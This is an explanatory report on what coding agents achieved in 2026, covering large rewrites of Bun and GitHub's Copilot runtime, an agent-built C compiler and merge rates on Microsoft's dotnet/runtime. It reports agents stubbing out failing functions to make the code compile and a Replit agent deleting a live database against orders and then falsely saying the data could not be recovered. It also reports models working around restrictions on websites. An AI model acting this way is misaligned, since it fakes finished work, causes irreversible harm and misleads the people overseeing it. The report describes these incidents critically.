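In May 2026 coding agents rewrote a program of half a million lines in 11 days, a job the program's creator thought would have taken three engineers about a year. Agents could also work through the night, and in one experiment they ran for two weeks. But experienced engineers planned these projects, set up the tests and stepped in when the agents went wrong. In everyday work on a large Microsoft codebase, maintainers merged about two thirds of an agent's pull requests.

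### Rewriting Bun

Jarred Sumner wrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in Zig, a language in which programmers must free unused memory themselves. Mistakes in doing this had caused many crashes and memory leaks. Rust prevents many such mistakes by refusing to compile the faulty code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026, starting the day after Dean's year ran out. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

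Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. A fourth agent applied the corrections.

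At peak, about 64 agents ran at once. None of the code worked at first, and the agents had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors before they could start on the failing tests. On 14 May the whole test suite, with more than a million checks, passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports.

Two minutes into the full run, agents began disrupting each other's unsaved work with commands in git, which tracks changes to the code, so Sumner had to forbid those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the failing functions with empty placeholders. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when he found a problem.

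The new version also had 19 known regressions, faults that the old version did not have. One came from a line that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Rust removes certain checks from the released version of a program. The line was one of these checks, and it contained a step that Bun needed, so a feature for web developers worked in test versions but broke in the released one. Sumner's team has fixed all 19 regressions.

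Tom Lockwood, a developer who distrusts claims that support an AI company's valuation, pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026) that Bun still had no numbered release containing the Rust code on 27 July. He also counted the open pull requests from Bun's bot, which he took to be Claude's work. They had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days, so agents seem to have been proposing changes faster than the team could handle them. But people were already relying on the rewrite, because Claude Code had run on it since 17 June. According to Sumner, hardly anyone noticed the change.

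### GitHub's rewrite and a new C compiler

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about 14 and a half weeks. Stephen Toub, a senior Microsoft engineer who led the work, wrote in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". He put the AI bill at around $120,000 and his own time at roughly three weeks, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

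GitHub promoted the rewrite as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026) argued in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software. No human read all 800,000 lines, though. GitHub limited the risk by moving one component at a time, and it kept releasing the product throughout. The move took 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub published its account in September, so some of the work may have come too late to count towards Dean's prediction.

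The third project was the earliest and had the least human involvement. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he had 16 agents write a compiler for the C programming language from scratch. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can carry out. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. In two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust. Their compiler could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites.

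The agents' compiler still couldn't replace a real one. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC, a standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Starting Linux on ordinary PCs also involves a step whose code must be smaller than 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes for that step, so it hands the step to GCC. Carlini tried hard to fix these shortcomings, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

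Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison quoted him calling it a "competent textbook implementation", and Lattner compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team. This is unusually direct support for Dean's prediction, because many junior engineers were on such a team a year or two earlier. Few undergraduates, however, would finish in two weeks.

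| Project | Result | Time | Cost of the AI | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig moved to Rust | 11 days | About $165,000 | One engineer planned the work and watched it on most days |
| GitHub Copilot software | More than 800,000 lines of Rust | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 | One engineer led it and teammates reviewed the code |
| C compiler | 100,000 lines of Rust | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | One researcher built the tests and the harness |

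### Why rewrites suit agents

Bun's rewrite was the kind of translation that Dean said agents do extremely well. The old program and its tests could settle most questions. An agent unsure how Bun should handle a strange file name could read the original Zig code, then run the tests to check whether the new code did the same. The tests were written in TypeScript, a different language from either version of Bun, so they worked on both without changes.

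Carlini's agents had no old program to copy, but C's well-established test suites and GCC were nearly as good. GCC could show whether a piece of code should work. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because with a faulty test "Claude will solve the wrong problem".

Even so, an old program and its tests are never quite a complete specification. All 19 of Bun's regressions got past a test suite with a million checks. Engineer's Codex warned that agents miss behaviour in the old system that nobody wrote down or tested. Human engineers miss it too, which is one reason rewrites have a bad reputation.

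A rewrite can also go quickly when a person makes all the decisions. Willison (2026) quoted the account of a developer who used hundreds of small prompts to move 25,000 lines of the Ladybird web browser's JavaScript engine to Rust. This took about two weeks, and would have taken several months by hand. The developer chose what to move and in what order, and required the output to match the old program's exactly. So a fast rewrite is good evidence that agents can write code to a clear specification, but not that they can manage the project.

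### Could agents work 24/7?

Dean said in July 2026 that agents could run for days or weeks on some problems but sometimes stopped after about ten interactions with their tools. Both can be true because being able to run for a long time differs from being able to finish a hard task, and an agent that can do either may still need someone to check on it.

Left alone, a coding agent eventually stops and waits for a person to answer a question or give it more work. In his experiment, Carlini kept each agent running with a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept notes on their progress for the next session to read. To claim a task, an agent saved a small file with the task's name, which kept the others from picking the same one.

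The 16 agents went through nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks. Even if they never paused, the average session lasted less than three hours, so the two weeks of work were a series of short jobs. This fits Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours of human work, which is far less than a person would need to write a compiler.

The method failed when the work could no longer be divided into short jobs. Building Linux is effectively a single test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of Linux while the agents' compiler handled only a random selection of files. If the result failed, the fault was in that selection, so each agent could look for a different bug. The agents could then work through the night again, but only because Carlini had worked out how to split up the problem.

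Bun's records also show agents saving changes to the code in most hours of the day and night, including 306 changes between two and three in the morning on 6 May. Slow disks sometimes held them up for minutes at a time, and the machine crashed several times. Since the rewrite, a program has fed strange input to parts of Bun around the clock and sent any failure to Claude, which writes a fix for a person to review. This had led to around 15 pull requests by July.

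Agents could do useful work around the clock by the deadline if someone had divided the work into pieces with reliable automatic checks. The evidence is much weaker for work where the agent has to decide what is worth doing, or where only a colleague can check the result and none is available overnight.

### How often do maintainers accept an agent's work?

Most junior engineers spend their time on small fixes and features, and seldom rewrite a whole program. The best record of agents doing this sort of work comes from Microsoft, which in March 2026 published ten months of results from the dotnet/runtime codebase. This is the core of its .NET programming platform and has about 14 million lines. Maintainers gave tasks to GitHub's cloud agent, which worked unsupervised and opened a pull request for people to review.

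The agent opened 878 pull requests between May 2025 and March 2026. Leaving out those still open, maintainers merged 67.9 percent. For Microsoft's own staff the figure was 87.1 percent, and for outside contributors it was 79.7 percent. The agent's success depended a good deal on the type of task:

| Type of task | Agent's pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| Removing old code | 77 | 84.7% |
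| Writing tests | 99 | 75.6% |
| Reorganising code | 86 | 69.7% |
| Fixing bugs | 317 | 69.4% |
| Adding features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Improving performance | 46 | 54.5% |

Dean had singled out performance work. The sample for it is small, but it suggests that this was still one of the agent's weaker areas a few weeks before the deadline.

These rates don't compare agents and people fairly, because maintainers gave the agent tasks they thought it could do and kept much of the harder work for themselves. The gap in ability may therefore be wider than the gap in merge rates. But some of the closed pull requests were useful. In one case, the tests the agent had to change showed that the supposed bug was a deliberate design choice, and Microsoft closed both the pull request and the original complaint.

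Reviewers often asked for changes before merging, and the agent made them, as a junior engineer would. METR's maintainer review allowed only one attempt, which helps explain why the merge rate looks so much better than METR's result. Merged work seems to have held up well. Microsoft later reversed 0.6 percent of the agent's merged changes and 0.8 percent of everyone else's, too small a difference to mean much.

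The agent made the kinds of mistakes beginners make. When asked to fix a bug in the handling of small amounts of encoded text, it fixed the reported case but didn't look for related ones, which a Microsoft engineer found later. When it had to remove outdated settings from the whole codebase, it searched only part of the code until a maintainer told it to look everywhere. It sometimes wrote tests that treated existing bugs as correct behaviour, which could make a later fix look like a mistake. It did worst on problems that required understanding how the whole system fits together. Microsoft gave up on one attempt to change cryptographic code after more than 20 revisions.

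Better preparation greatly improved the agent's results. At first the agent could not download what it needed to build the program, so it submitted code it had never compiled, and maintainers merged 38.1 percent of its pull requests. After they fixed the access problem and wrote basic instructions, the rate rose to 69 percent. They kept adding to the instructions for months, much as Dean and Ghemawat did with their skill file, but the rate was still only about 71 percent in early 2026. The models had improved by then, but the maintainers had probably also begun assigning more ambitious tasks.

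The agent's speed created a new problem, because running it all night is much less useful if nobody has time to review its code. On a flight in January 2026, a Microsoft engineer used a phone to start nine pull requests. Each needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so a few hours of giving instructions created up to nine hours of work for colleagues. The team eventually merged seven of the pull requests, but three of the nine were still open a week later.

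Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. This figure counts code by who or what typed it, so a change that an engineer plans in detail and a model writes out adds as much as one that an agent handles entirely.

### Did AI make engineers faster?

For a while, the best-known evidence suggested that AI slowed developers down. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

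That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR had trouble repeating the trial in 2026 because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the new trial likely underestimated its benefit. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year before, but could not reliably estimate how much more.

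Neither trial tests Dean's prediction directly. A senior engineer may well lose time explaining work to a human junior and correcting the result, but that doesn't show that the junior is working below the level of a junior engineer.

### What can go wrong without supervision

An agent with access to a live system can do serious damage in seconds. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out and had told it to make no further changes. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't recover the data. Replit apologised and began separating its agent's development databases from live ones.

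A human junior could make the same mistake, and a careful employer would not give a new recruit the power to delete a live database. Newer models still need such limits. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that in most cases where its models took unintended actions on real websites, they had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This matters for the "24/7" part of the prediction, because an employer gains little from an agent that can work all night if someone has to watch it.

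Carlini, who used to test companies' products for security holes, was uneasy about his own success for a related reason. He wrote that when agents work alone, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done, "when this is rarely the case".

### Junior hiring

The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in records from the payroll company ADP that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers fared much better. Most of that fall came before Dean made his prediction, and higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed to it, so the figures can't show whether an agent could do a junior engineer's work in 2026.
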